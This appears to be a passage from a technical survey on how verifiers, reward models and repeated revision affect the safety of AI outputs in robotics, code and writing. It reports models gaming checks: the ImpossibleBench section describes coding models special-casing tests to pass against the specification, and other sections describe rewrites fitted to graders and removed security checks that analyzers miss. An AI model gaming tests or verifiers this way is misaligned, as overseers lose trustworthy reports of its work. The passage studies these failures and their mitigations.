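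The verifier was a second copy of the physics simulator. It predicted the next five control steps for each chunk and gave equal weight to safety and progress on the task. Khattar and colleagues introduced errors into this copy only. One version added random errors to the predicted positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction. In another, the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, and in a third it responded too strongly. The robot always moved in the accurate simulator, so any harm came from poor choices among the chunks.

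| Verifier | Safe completion, N = 1 | Safe completion, N = 75 | Violations, N = 1 | Violations, N = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 43.8% | 49.8% | 10.3% | 4.5% |
| Faulty, average of three kinds | 43.8% | 47.0% | 10.3% | 9.1% |

On average, selection with a faulty verifier was still slightly safer than no selection, but the verifier's errors removed most of the safety gain. In some groups of tasks, violations rose with more candidates. In five human–robot interaction tasks, when the simulated arm responded too strongly, the violation rate rose from 10 per cent with 30 candidates to 18 per cent with 75. On a banana task, when the arm responded too weakly, it rose from 40 per cent with five candidates to 80 per cent with 50, though each figure comes from only ten runs.

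Khattar and colleagues acknowledge that they picked out these worst cases after seeing the results. With 60 cases, three kinds of error and several values of $N$, some curves would turn upwards by chance. They repeated the human–robot group with 18 runs per task, and violations again rose, from 13 to 20 per cent. When they repeated a second group that had looked bad, the pattern was weaker. In both groups the predicted reward also fell as $N$ went from 30 to 75, so the worsening is not a clear case of search raising a false score.

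#### Unsafe movements that look safe

Individual decisions provide better evidence. The robot can choose an unsafe movement because the verifier predicts the violation but gives more weight to the progress. This could happen even with a perfect verifier, and a filter that rejects every predicted violation would prevent it. The robot can also choose an unsafe movement because the verifier fails to predict the violation, and a filter that relies on the same prediction can't prevent that.

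To count this second kind, Khattar and colleagues took saved decisions from 40 of the task cases, with errors in the predicted object positions. They applied a filter-then-rank rule, which discarded every chunk with a predicted violation and then chose the remaining chunk with the most predicted progress. The rule chose an unsafe chunk at 95 decisions when given the first five candidates and at 161 when given all 75.

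Part of that increase may come from counting more decisions. At 268 decisions, none of the first five candidates looked safe, so the rule chose nothing and those decisions weren't counted. With 75 candidates, every decision had at least one that looked safe, so all of them were counted. The added decisions were probably more dangerous than average. But missed violations also rose under the other two kinds of error, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42, in tests where the robot always chose something and the number of decisions hardly changed.

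These results come from simulations with errors that the experimenters designed. A real robot's verifier may make smaller errors, or errors that affect all candidates about equally and so leave their ranking unchanged. The earlier experiments with CoVer-VLA and VERITAS showed that imperfect verifiers can improve task success on real arms, but did not measure how many unsafe movements the verifiers missed.

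### Choosing less greedily

One remedy is to stop giving the win automatically to the highest score. Soft best-of-N, which Khalaf and colleagues study, draws the winner at random with probabilities that favour high scores:

$$\Pr[\text{return } i]=\frac{e^{k\hat r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{k\hat r_j}} .$$

The constant $k$ sets how strongly the choice depends on the scores. At $k=0$ every candidate is equally likely, and as $k$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. If three candidates score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and $k=10$, their chances of being selected are about 72, 27 and 1 per cent. A single inflated score therefore matters less when several good candidates score nearly as well. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) reports a similar benefit from adding random noise to the selection. If the verifier's errors are normally distributed, its average overestimate of the selected candidate keeps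 growing with $N$ under ordinary best-of-N but levels off when noise is added.

Khattar and colleagues tried soft selection on their robot tasks with 75 candidates. At the best of four settings for each faulty simulator, violations fell from 7.8 to 5.2 per cent when the arm responded too weakly, and from 9.5 to 7.2 per cent when it responded too strongly. With errors in the object positions, they fell only from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. The best setting differed each time, so an operator who does not know what kind of error the verifier makes would have to guess which setting to use. Very soft selection lost most of the benefit of having a verifier.

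Khattar and colleagues also adjusted the weights on safety and progress to suit each kind of error. This greatly reduced violations in the human–robot group but raised them from 3.2 to 5.1 per cent across the tasks with a weakly responding arm. For errors in object positions, the fitting procedure set the weight on safety to zero, presumably because the safety predictions were too noisy to be useful. Violations then rose from 8.5 to 9.2 per cent.

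### Stopping at the right number

If true quality rises and then falls, the operator can try to stop at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-N, average true quality either moves in one direction as $N$ grows or turns exactly once. Their method, HedgeTune, looks for that turning point. For best-of-N it solves

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0,$$

where $r(u)$ is the true quality of an output at position $u$ in the verifier's ranking. The left side is the rate at which average quality changes with $N$. In the invented case where the top 1 per cent of outputs are worthless, the solution is 9.5, and nine and ten draws turn out to be equally good. HedgeTune can set the sharpness of soft best-of-N in the same way.

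HedgeTune needs true quality scores for a sample of outputs, which might come from human raters or a better but more expensive model. Khalaf and colleagues consider this practical as a one-time calibration. The calibration works better for common faults, such as a preference for long answers, than for rare dangers. If one output in 10,000 is a poison recipe that the verifier scores highly, a calibration sample of 1,000 outputs will contain none about 90 per cent of the time, and HedgeTune will recommend too many draws. The right $N$ can also differ between prompts, so a setting that works on average may be far too high for the few prompts where the verifier is badly wrong.

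### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Verifiers may fail at the top of the ranking because the outputs there are unlike anything in their training data. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, therefore subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each score. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal response to ordinary answers. On a new answer, the network's error indicates how unusual the answer is. The system ranks the candidates by

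$$\hat r(x,y)-w\,e(x,y),$$

where $e$ is that error and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3 per cent but fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 candidates. With the penalty, accuracy was 81.1 per cent with 512 candidates. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

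The penalty, which Yu and colleagues trained on GSM8K, transferred only partly to BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. With 512 candidates, the reward model alone reached 1.7 per cent accuracy. Adding the penalty raised this to 11.0 per cent, but the reward model was so unreliable on these tasks that using the penalty alone worked better, at 22.1 per cent.

Yu and colleagues expect the method to work for safety too but did not test it there. It would do little to catch unsafe outputs that are familiar. If a code model often pastes user input into database commands, for example, a network trained on the model's ordinary programs would give that flaw little or no penalty. An operator would therefore still need a filter that recognises common dangers. The method could also penalise a program that is unusual but safe.

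### Limiting the departure from the filtered candidates

The remaining remedy puts a ceiling on how much the ranking can favour any candidate. Huang and colleagues developed it for plain best-of-N, and Wachi and colleagues adapted it to candidates that have passed a safety filter:

1. Draw $N$ candidates and discard those that fail the filter, leaving $m$.
2. Cut off extreme reward scores, so that the remaining scores span a fixed range $R$.
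3. Give each candidate the weight $w_i=\max\{0,(\hat r_i-\mu)/\beta\}$, with $\mu$ chosen so that the weights average 1.
4. Return candidate $i$ with probability $w_i/m$.

Suppose four accepted candidates score 3, 2, 1 and 0, and $\beta=1$. Then $\mu=2/3$, and their chances of being chosen are 58, 33, 8 and 0 per cent. No weight can exceed $1+R/\beta$, which is 4 here. With 100 accepted candidates in the same score range, the top one would be chosen at most 4 per cent of the time. Ordinary ranking would choose it every time, however many others there were.

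This limits amplification. If a share $\kappa$ of accepted outputs is unsafe, the probability of returning an unsafe one is at most

$$\kappa+\sqrt{\frac{R}{\beta}\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}$$

for every $N$. In the simulation with 39 per cent safe and 1 per cent unsafe accepted candidates, $\kappa$ is 2.5 per cent. With $R=4$ and $\beta=1$, the formula guarantees only that unsafe choices stay below 34 per cent. The measured rate was much better, between 1.5 and 2.4 per cent at every $N$, where ordinary ranking had reached 99.96 per cent.

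The ceiling does not remove contamination, since the unsafe outputs that passed the filter are still among the candidates. It helps most when the reward model prefers unsafe answers. When the model does not, the ceiling can do slight harm by limiting a ranking that would have helped. With the Skywork reward model and 256 candidates, the limited method returned unsafe answers 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6.8 per cent for ordinary ranking.

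The operator also has to choose $\beta$. A small value allows strong preferences, which brings back the original problem. In the simulation with 8,192 candidates, reducing $\beta$ from 1 to 0.02 raised unsafe choices from 1.5 to 15.2 per cent. A large value makes the choice nearly random, which loses most of the benefit of drawing many candidates. Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right $\beta$, their method achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee, which does not weaken as $N$ grows. But the right $\beta$ depends on the size of the reward model's errors and on how well the generator covers good answers, and the operator usually knows neither. Yu and colleagues add that the method is too conservative in practice, because it restrains the preference for good unusual answers as much as for bad ones.

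These guarantees also require the generator to draw candidates independently, so they do not cover a system that uses the verifier's response to one draft to write the next.

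## How repeated revision drifts towards pleasing the verifier

A system that revises its output in response to a verifier can need far fewer drafts than selection to produce an output that the verifier wrongly accepts. Suppose a verifier checks for ten surface features, such as a warning label or a comment about input checks, and accepts only drafts that have all ten. If a fresh draft has each feature half the time, independently, it has all ten with probability $1/2^{10}$, so selection needs 1,024 drafts on average. The average draft lacks five features, so a system told about one missing feature per round needs five rounds of revision on average, and a system given the whole list needs one.

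Those features do not necessarily make the output safer. The limit on how far best-of-N can favour any one output does not apply here, because each revision depends on the complaint about the previous draft. When complaints are accurate, the same dependence speeds up real repair, which is why records of successful attacks helped so much in the experiments with FALCON.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running loops in which one language model rewrote another's instructions and a third graded the results. All the models were released in 2026. During retries, the rewriting model could see every objection to its earlier drafts, and Wahi identifies this as how a loop can come to fit the grader instead of the task. In an example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a rewrite adopted vocabulary the grader favoured. The share of explanations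 that the grader accepted rose from 23.1 to 80 per cent, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Because these loops revise a standing prompt, such a shortcut affects every later output.

### Gaming, drift and new faults

Revision can go wrong in ways other than pleasing the grader. Suppose a static analyzer reports the SQL injection flaw in the bank-balance function, and a model revises the function until the warning disappears.

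- Gaming the verifier: the model moves the unsafe line into a helper function that the analyzer cannot follow. The warning goes away, but the flaw remains.
- Drifting from the specification: the model makes the function reject any name that contains punctuation. The attack fails, but a customer called O'Brien can no longer look up a balance.
- Introducing a new fault: the model adds the correct placeholder, but while tidying up it deletes the check that the user is allowed to see the account.

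Gaming requires a verifier that makes mistakes, but drift and new faults can happen even if the verifier is always right about the one property it checks, or if there is no verifier. The verifier's score doesn't reveal any of these problems, so detecting them requires a separate measure of quality.

### Essays that impressed only their own judge

An early demonstration, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), used human readers as that separate measure. It started with 23 college application essays by real applicants. A model acting as judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested improvements. The same model, acting as author, then rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran for five rounds. GPT-3.5 played both roles in one set of runs and GPT-4 in another. Three people scored each version against the same rubric, and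 nobody scored two versions from the same run.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores stalled and then fell in the last round. The human readers agreed with the judge only about grammar and punctuation, which kept improving. On depth, detail and style, they saw no gain after the first rewrite or thought the later essays were worse. With GPT-4, the gap between judge and human scores was smaller, and human scores rose in the later rounds.

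Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. When author and judge saw the same history, GPT-3.5's scores diverged clearly from the human scores, more so with three shared rounds than with one. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. With only 23 essays in each setting, the study could have missed a real but smaller gap.

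The paper's proposed explanation is that the author and judge are the same model and share the same blind spots, so the essays move towards versions that both overrate. Another of its results makes this doubtful. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without access to earlier rounds, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the inflation came from a blind spot in GPT-3.5, that copy should have overrated the essays too. The inflation more likely came from the conversation history, because a judge with its own earlier advice in context may score a draft higher for following it.

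### What newer models do

Later models still game a verifier when honest work cannot satisfy it, although the smaller gap with GPT-4 had raised the hope that stronger models would be less prone to this. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding models software tasks with tests that contradicted the written specification, and told the models to follow the specification. A program could pass only by violating it, for instance by recognising a particular test and returning the expected value. Averaged over models that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the pass rate on these tasks rose from 33 per cent with a single submission to 38 per cent when models could see the failed tests and submit again. On the ordinary versions of the tasks, it rose from 80 to 83 per cent. Feedback therefore increased gaming slightly more than it increased honest success, although most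 of the gaming needed no second submission.

New faults also remain common. In Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, 19 models edited documents from 52 professional fields and then reversed each edit, so a perfect editor would end with the original document. One task was to split an accounting ledger into files by type of expense and then merge them back. After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had corrupted an average of 25 per cent of the content. Gemini's score for matching the original fell from 96.8 per cent after two edits to 80.9 per cent after 20.

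No verifier was involved, so none of this damage came from gaming one. The exception was Python files, which 17 of the 19 models preserved. Laban and colleagues chose edits that reorganise a whole document, and a fix to one paragraph should do less harm. But a chat system that rewrites its entire answer in every round could lose a warning or change a dose in the same way.

### Does revised code become safer?

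Three studies appear to disagree about whether repeated revision makes code more secure. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, found that vulnerabilities accumulated as a model kept improving a program. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, also found that many programs became less secure. But Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, found that security improved in every round. They used Reflexion, a method in which a model sees its past attempts and the feedback on them before it tries again.

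| | Shukla and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Datta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Five open-weight code models |
| Starting code | 10 programs with no known flaws | 24 programs with defences in place | First drafts for 1,404 tasks |
| Request | More speed, more features, better security or general improvement | The same four | Remove the reported flaws |
| Feedback | None | None | Report from a flaw detector |
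| Rounds | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Judge | Static analyzers and manual review | The analyzer Semgrep | The same flaw detector |
| Result | Flaws per program rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 6.2 in the last | 43.7% of 96 runs ended with more flaws than they began with | Secure programs rose from 70.74% to 79.43% |

The starting code alone could produce opposite trends. Suppose each round of revision fixes 20 per cent of the insecure programs and breaks 2 per cent of the secure ones. If $s$ is the share of programs that are secure, fixes and breakages balance when

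$$0.20\,(1-s)=0.02\,s,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s\approx 0.91 .$$

If all the programs are secure at the start, the secure share will fall from 100 per cent to about 92 per cent over ten rounds. If 70 per cent are secure at the start, it will rise to about 89 per cent. An experimenter will report degradation in the first case and improvement in the second, even though the model behaves identically in both.

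This cannot be the whole explanation, because Shukla and colleagues found that the number of flaws per program kept growing. The requests account for part of that growth. Asking for new features led to 158 distinct flaws across their experiment, while asking for better security led to 38. In the runs of Chen and colleagues, 52.8 per cent ended with more flaws under requests for features and 28.6 per cent under requests for security. (Their rates for the four kinds of request average 41 per cent, not 43.7, so they are probably approximate.)

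Even so, asking the model for security did not reliably make the programs more secure. In Shukla and colleagues' experiment, only 27 per cent of the security-focused rounds were a net improvement, mostly among the first three. Over all ten rounds, the programs became less secure. Early on, the model added checks and fixed obvious memory errors. Later, it replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own and added layers of protection that did not fit together. When asked for general improvements, the model removed the placeholders from one database function in the second round while simplifying the code.

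In the Reflexion study by Datta and colleagues, the model received specific reports of what to fix, which probably helped. But the detector that produced the reports also decided which programs counted as secure, so a revision that left a flaw in place but stopped the detector from reporting it would count as a repair. This kind of overlap mattered in the experiment by Lunghi and colleagues, where most of the gain disappeared under an independent judge. Datta and colleagues also did not test whether the programs still worked, so drift from the task would not have affected the score. They did count new flaws, and at most 1 to 2 per cent of programs went from secure to insecure in a round.

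The number of rounds explains much of the remaining disagreement. In the Reflexion study, the average gain was 6 percentage points in the first round, 1.66 in the second and 1.03 in the third. The study stopped at about the point where improvements became rare in Shukla and colleagues' security-focused runs.

#### The same runs, counted twice

A single set of runs can also give very different rates. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) studied 5,968 runs in which Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Large wrote cloud configurations and revised them for up to five rounds, using error reports from the analyzer Checkov. They looked for checks that a configuration passed in one round and failed in the next.

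Suppose a revision leaves one of a configuration's two encrypted storage areas unencrypted, so that the encryption check fails for that area but passes for the other. If such partial failures count as new faults, 13.8 per cent of runs had at least one new fault, but only 3.3 per cent did if a check has to fail everywhere to count. Agyekum and Santos prefer the lower figure and regard most of the difference as a measurement artefact. That seems too lenient for safety, because an attacker needs only one unencrypted storage area.

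Both figures may also understate the problem. The data contain only 4,440 pairs of consecutive versions that Checkov could compare, so at least a quarter of the 5,968 runs had no pair in which a new fault could appear. Among the pairs, the rates were 24.8 and 5.2 per cent.

Earlier studies of this kind of repair had reported the best score so far in each run, which cannot fall. The actual average pass rate rose from 73.2 per cent for first drafts to 83.1 after three rounds and 83.4 after four, then fell to 82.6 after five. Runs that passed every check stopped early, so the later averages cover harder cases, but there was little left to gain after the third round.

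#### When an analyzer guards every round

Newer models add fewer of the flaws that analyzers recognise. When Chen and colleagues counted only serious flaws, 10.5 per cent of runs with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 per cent with DeepSeek-V3 ended worse than they began. They did not report this count for GPT-4o, so the improvement over that model is uncertain. A separate reviewer, Claude Opus 4.5, found that 42.5 to 52.5 per cent of the runs ended with more reliability problems, such as unfinished functions, than they began with.

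One safeguard is to run the analyzer after every round and reject any revision that adds a flaw. With GPT-5-Nano, this reduced the share of runs that ended with more serious flaws, as measured by Semgrep, from 11.5 per cent to zero. But the share in which the reviewer found more hidden security problems rose from 12.5 to 20.8 per cent. In one case, a user asked for simpler code and the model deleted the function that validated user input. The database queries still had their placeholders, so Semgrep reported nothing.

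Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treats a clean scan as proof of safety and then attempts larger changes. The evidence for an increase is weak. If each method ran 96 times, as in their comparison of models, the increase is from 12 runs to 20, which could be chance. The evidence is stronger that about a fifth of the runs had a problem despite a perfect score from the analyzer.

### Which failures a projection avoids

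Projection avoids gaming if the safe set is exact. Every command in the set is safe, so there is no mistake to exploit.

It also limits drift. Each correction starts from the policy's newest proposal and changes it as little as possible, so edits to the commands do not accumulate. But the robot's position carries over between steps, and the earlier experiments with barrier functions showed that repeated small corrections can move an arm to a position where its policy no longer works.

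The biggest difference between projection and rewriting is that projection can avoid introducing new faults, because it can satisfy every constraint at once. Suppose two motors hold up a load. The first may supply at most 0.2 units of force, and together they must supply at least 1. The policy outputs 0.8 and 0.4, which breaks the first motor's limit. Making the smallest change that fixes only this limit gives 0.2 and 0.4, and the load falls. Then making the smallest change that restores the total gives 0.4 and 0.6, which breaks the limit again. Projecting the original output onto both constraints together gives 0.2 and 0.8, which satisfies both.

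Rewriting often resembles the one-at-a-time version. In 28.5 per cent of the runs that Agyekum and Santos studied, the result of at least one check changed and later changed back. Projection still doesn't protect against a hazard that nobody wrote down as a constraint. For example, a command that avoids a person's hand may knock over a kettle if no constraint covers kettles.

These advantages weaken when the safe set comes from a learned model. Suppose speeds up to 0.4 metres per second are safe, but a classifier also wrongly accepts speeds between 0.90 and 0.92. If a policy proposes speeds evenly between 0 and 1, rejection sampling returns a speed from the faulty range about 5 per cent of the time. A single projection from 1.0, with no rounds of feedback, always returns 0.92, because the classifier accepts it and the closest safe speed, 0.4, is much further away.

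This agrees with the general point in Wahi's framework that a small change can be enough to reach a nearby scoring error. Keeping each correction small therefore limits how much the output changes, but not how wrong the verifier is about the result. Even without such isolated errors, corrected commands can be unsafe if the verifier slightly misjudges the boundary, because projection places them on the estimated boundary.

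### Few rounds and a way to stop

Studies of code support limiting revision to a few rounds. Datta and colleagues recommend one round by default, with more only for programs that remain insecure. Shukla and colleagues advise at most three rounds before a person reviews the code, and Agyekum and Santos also settle on three. These limits come from models that are now old, so an operator should measure how many rounds it takes before the current model's revisions stop helping.

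Extra rounds can do harm because a reviewer that has to find problems will usually report some. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 programs, documents and scripts, each with five planted errors. In a single review, it found an average of 2.64 planted errors and made an average of 5.23 false complaints. After a question-and-answer exchange with the author and a second review, those averages rose to 3.03 and 8.47. Some of the "false" complaints may concern real errors that Song did not plant. But if a reviser acts on all of them, the second review gives it many more reasons to change sound text than to correct a mistake.

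The model also needs an acceptable way to stop. Zhong and colleagues let models flag an impossible task for a person instead of continuing. The rate of gaming fell from 54 to 9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for its o3, with only a small loss on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less, so the option alone is not a dependable safeguard.

### A final judge that took no part in the revision

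The essay experiment suggests that the last judge should see only the finished output. The simplest way to do this is to start a new session with the same model, though the evidence for it is mixed. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 looked for the planted errors in the same 30 items under several conditions. On F1, which combines missed errors and false alarms, a fresh session scored 28.6 per cent and a second review in the original session scored 21.7 per cent. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1 per cent, which was not significantly different statistically from the fresh session. A fresh session is therefore better for a second review, but even there the model found only 27 per cent of the errors.

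A judge from another company may share the same weaknesses. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models from the Qwen3 family on mathematics problems, using a model's own verdicts as the reward. The judge's pass rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while true accuracy stayed at 20 per cent. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers, which shows that different judges can agree in accepting a wrong answer. The figure may not apply to revision, because training applies more pressure than a few rounds of revision and the models could not reason at length before answering.

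A different kind of check is more independent than another model's opinion. Wahi lets mechanical rules overrule the model judge and keeps a set of test cases that the revising model never sees. In one early loop, a rewrite deleted the entire scoring rubric, so the model returned no ratings and the software silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for each. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the loop accepted the rewrite. A rule requiring the ratings to be present would have rejected it.

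### Checking that earlier protections survive

A verifier that looks only for flaws can miss the removal of a defence. SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, the system that Chen and colleagues built, therefore begins each round by listing the protections already in the program, such as functions that validate input, permission checks and database placeholders. It accepts a revision only if

1. the program passes its tests,
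2. the analyzer reports no increase in serious flaws,
3. the change stays within a limit on added and deleted lines, and
4. the essential protections are still there.

If a revision fails, the system sends the model the condition that the revision broke, and the model can try again. After too many failures, the system restores the last accepted version. The model may move a protection to another part of the program if the system confirms that the new version covers the same cases.

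With GPT-5-Nano, hidden security problems increased in 2.1 per cent of runs, compared with 12.5 per cent without safeguards and 20.8 per cent with the analyzer alone. Claude Opus 4.5, which had no part in accepting the revisions, judged these outcomes, though its verdicts may contain errors. Results from Agyekum and Santos also support the limit on lines. In their study, revisions that introduced a new fault changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for those that did not.

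With these protections, SCAFFOLD-CEGIS completed 77 per cent of the requested revisions, while the unprotected model completed all of them. The system can also protect only the defences on its list, which it builds from function names, known code patterns and the paths that user input takes through the program. An unusual defence that matches none of these could still disappear without triggering a rejection.

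## How much risk remains once the verifier says yes

Whether a program was revised or freshly drawn, it can pass its tests and the analyzer's checks and still lack a defence that nobody thought to check for. The operator therefore needs to know how often an accepted output is unsafe.

### From error rates to residual risk

Let $p$ be the share of drafts that are safe, $f$ the false-acceptance rate (the share of unsafe drafts that the verifier passes) and $t$ the true-acceptance rate (the share of safe drafts that it passes). A draft is both unsafe and accepted with probability $(1-p)f$, and both safe and accepted with probability $pt$. The unsafe share of accepted outputs is therefore

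$$\frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f+pt}.$$

Suppose $p=0.7$, $f=0.1$ and $t=0.95$. Out of 1,000 drafts, 700 are safe and 665 of those pass. The other 300 are unsafe and 30 of them pass. So 30 of the 695 accepted drafts are unsafe, or 4.3 per cent.

Drawing again after a rejection doesn't change that figure, because every new draft faces the same rates. An accepted draft is unsafe 4.3 per cent of the time whether it was the first or the fiftieth. More draws only make it less likely that the system ends with nothing to return. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves an exact formula for the chance of returning a correct answer after $N$ draws. Its counterpart for unsafe outputs, with $s=(1-p)f+pt$ as the chance that a draft passes, is

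$$\frac{(1-p)f}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

In the example, 3.0 per cent of requests end in an unsafe release with one draw and 4.2 per cent with three, levelling off at 4.3 per cent with more draws. The risk per request rises because fewer requests end in a refusal, even though the risk per released output stays fixed. These figures assume that the system returns the first draft that passes, or a random one of those that pass. The work on safety hacking showed that ranking the accepted drafts by quality can make the result much worse.

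### The same formula for rewritten outputs

Rewriting changes $p$ because a good reviser turns unsafe drafts into safe ones. It may also change $f$ if the reviser learns what the verifier rejects. The numbers below are again illustrative.

| Outputs | Safe share $p$ | False acceptance $f$ | True acceptance $t$ | Unsafe share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh drafts | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 4.3% |
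| Rewrites, verifier as accurate as before | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.2% |
| Rewrites fitted to the verifier | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 4.5% |

Rewriting loses all its advantage once $f$ reaches about 0.39. $f$ can rise by that much, at least under strong optimization pressure. In Zhou's training experiment, the judge's pass rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent while accuracy stayed at 20 per cent. If the judge passed all the correct answers, $f$ rose from 0.65 to 0.925. Rewriting would probably raise $f$ less than training did.

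The table also makes rewriting look better than it is, because most systems rewrite only the drafts that the verifier rejects and release the rest unchanged. With the figures above, 695 of 1,000 first drafts go out unchanged, including 30 unsafe ones. The system rewrites the other 305, and only about three unsafe rewrites pass if $f$ stays at 0.1. Overall, 3.4 per cent of released outputs are unsafe, and nearly all of those are first drafts that were never rewritten. Only a better verifier or a better generator can reduce that part of the risk.

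### Hard requests and the limits of resampling

Extra draws leave the risk unchanged for a single request with a fixed $p$, but not across many requests, because easy requests succeed early and the later draws go mostly to hard ones.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the remaining risk on short programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*. A model kept writing programs until one passed the ordinary tests in the HumanEval benchmark. A much larger set of hidden tests, HumanEval+, then checked whether the accepted program was correct. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also rounded every number down to a whole number, but it passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

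Such mistakes limit accuracy, however much computing is used. Stroebl and colleagues found that the limit was lower for weaker models, and that many of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. This is partly because weaker models produce more wrong programs that could pass the tests. Suppose the tests pass a quarter of wrong programs and all correct ones. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, 3 per cent of its accepted programs are wrong. If it is right 30 per cent of the time, 37 per cent are wrong. Strong models do have a small disadvantage. On three sets of programming tasks, Iyengar found that $f$, the share of wrong programs that pass, rises with the generator's ability, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler.

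Stroebl and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1 8B imply that programs accepted on later attempts are more likely to be wrong. About 58 per cent of tasks were easy for the model, which wrote a correct program on 87 per cent of attempts at them. The rest were hard, and only 13 per cent of attempts at them were correct. The tests passed every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. At these rates, 16 per cent of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong. After two rejections, the task is almost certainly hard, and a program accepted on the third attempt is wrong 58 per cent of the time. With unlimited attempts, 28 per cent of all accepted programs are wrong.

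To find the best stopping point, they gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed, and ignored computing costs. The best number of attempts was often below ten. With a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four models plotted, and with a high enough penalty it was zero, meaning the model should not have attempted the tasks. The number varied considerably between models, and when the penalty was small it was much higher for the Code Llama and Command models, whose errors accumulated slowly.

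These models are old, and newer ones would solve most of the tasks easily. But the effect depends only on some requests being much harder than others, which is likely to be true of safety. If an attacker finds a prompt for which just 1 per cent of a chat model's drafts are safe, with $f=0.1$ and $t=0.95$ as before, the system releases an unsafe reply 10 per cent of the time with one draw, 62 per cent with ten, and 91 per cent with no limit. A low cap on the number of draws therefore reduces this risk as well as saving compute.

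### How accurate real verifiers are

A false-acceptance rate of 0.1 is optimistic for the static analyzers that many code systems rely on. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two of them with human judgment on 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o wrote, ten for each of 108 tasks. Each task targeted one known weakness. One reviewer checked every program for its task's weakness, and a second independently checked one program per task and nearly always agreed.

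The reviewers found 61 per cent of the programs secure. Semgrep passed 60 per cent, but these were often different programs, so its verdict matched the reviewers' in only 65 per cent of cases. CodeQL passed 80 per cent and matched the reviewers in 61 per cent of cases, the same rate that a tool would have achieved by passing every program.

Overall agreement hides the figure that matters most for residual risk. Semgrep caught 54 per cent of the vulnerable programs and CodeQL 34 per cent, so $f$ was about 0.46 and 0.66. From these rates and the tools' false alarms, about 30 per cent of the programs that Semgrep passed were vulnerable, and about 32 per cent of those that CodeQL passed. Without any filter it was 39 per cent. (The paper's detection rates and its agreement figures don't fit together exactly, so these shares are approximate.)

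The true shares are probably higher, because the reviewers looked only for the weakness that each task targeted. But an analyzer might do better on first drafts, because GPT-4o had already criticised and revised these programs, which may have removed the flaws that are easiest to detect. Only 61 per cent of the revised programs were secure, so the assumption that 90 per cent of rewrites are safe can be generous. One revised program was meant to allow redirects only to example.com, but its check could let through an address such as `https://example.com@evil.com`. Neither analyzer raised an alert, and GPT-4o repeatedly offered this code as secure.

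#### Asking more judges

When the verifier is a language model, taking a majority vote of several verdicts works well if their errors are independent. With $f=0.1$ and $t=0.95$, a majority of three independent verdicts passes only 2.8 per cent of unsafe outputs, and the residual risk in the first example falls from 4.3 to 1.2 per cent.

Real judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Voting amplifies the majority verdict, whether right or wrong, and Iyengar proves that with many candidates it lowers precision exactly when it raises false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Suppose every judge rejects half of the unsafe outputs, and each judge accepts the other half 80 per cent of the time. One verdict then gives $f=0.40$, and a majority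 of three gives 0.45. With $p=0.7$ and $t=0.95$ for a single verdict, the unsafe share of accepted outputs rises from 15.3 to 16.2 per cent, even though voting uses three times as many verdicts. Real judges met Iyengar's condition for lower precision on those mathematics problems but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, so an operator has to measure whether the condition holds.

### An estimated rate against a conditional guarantee

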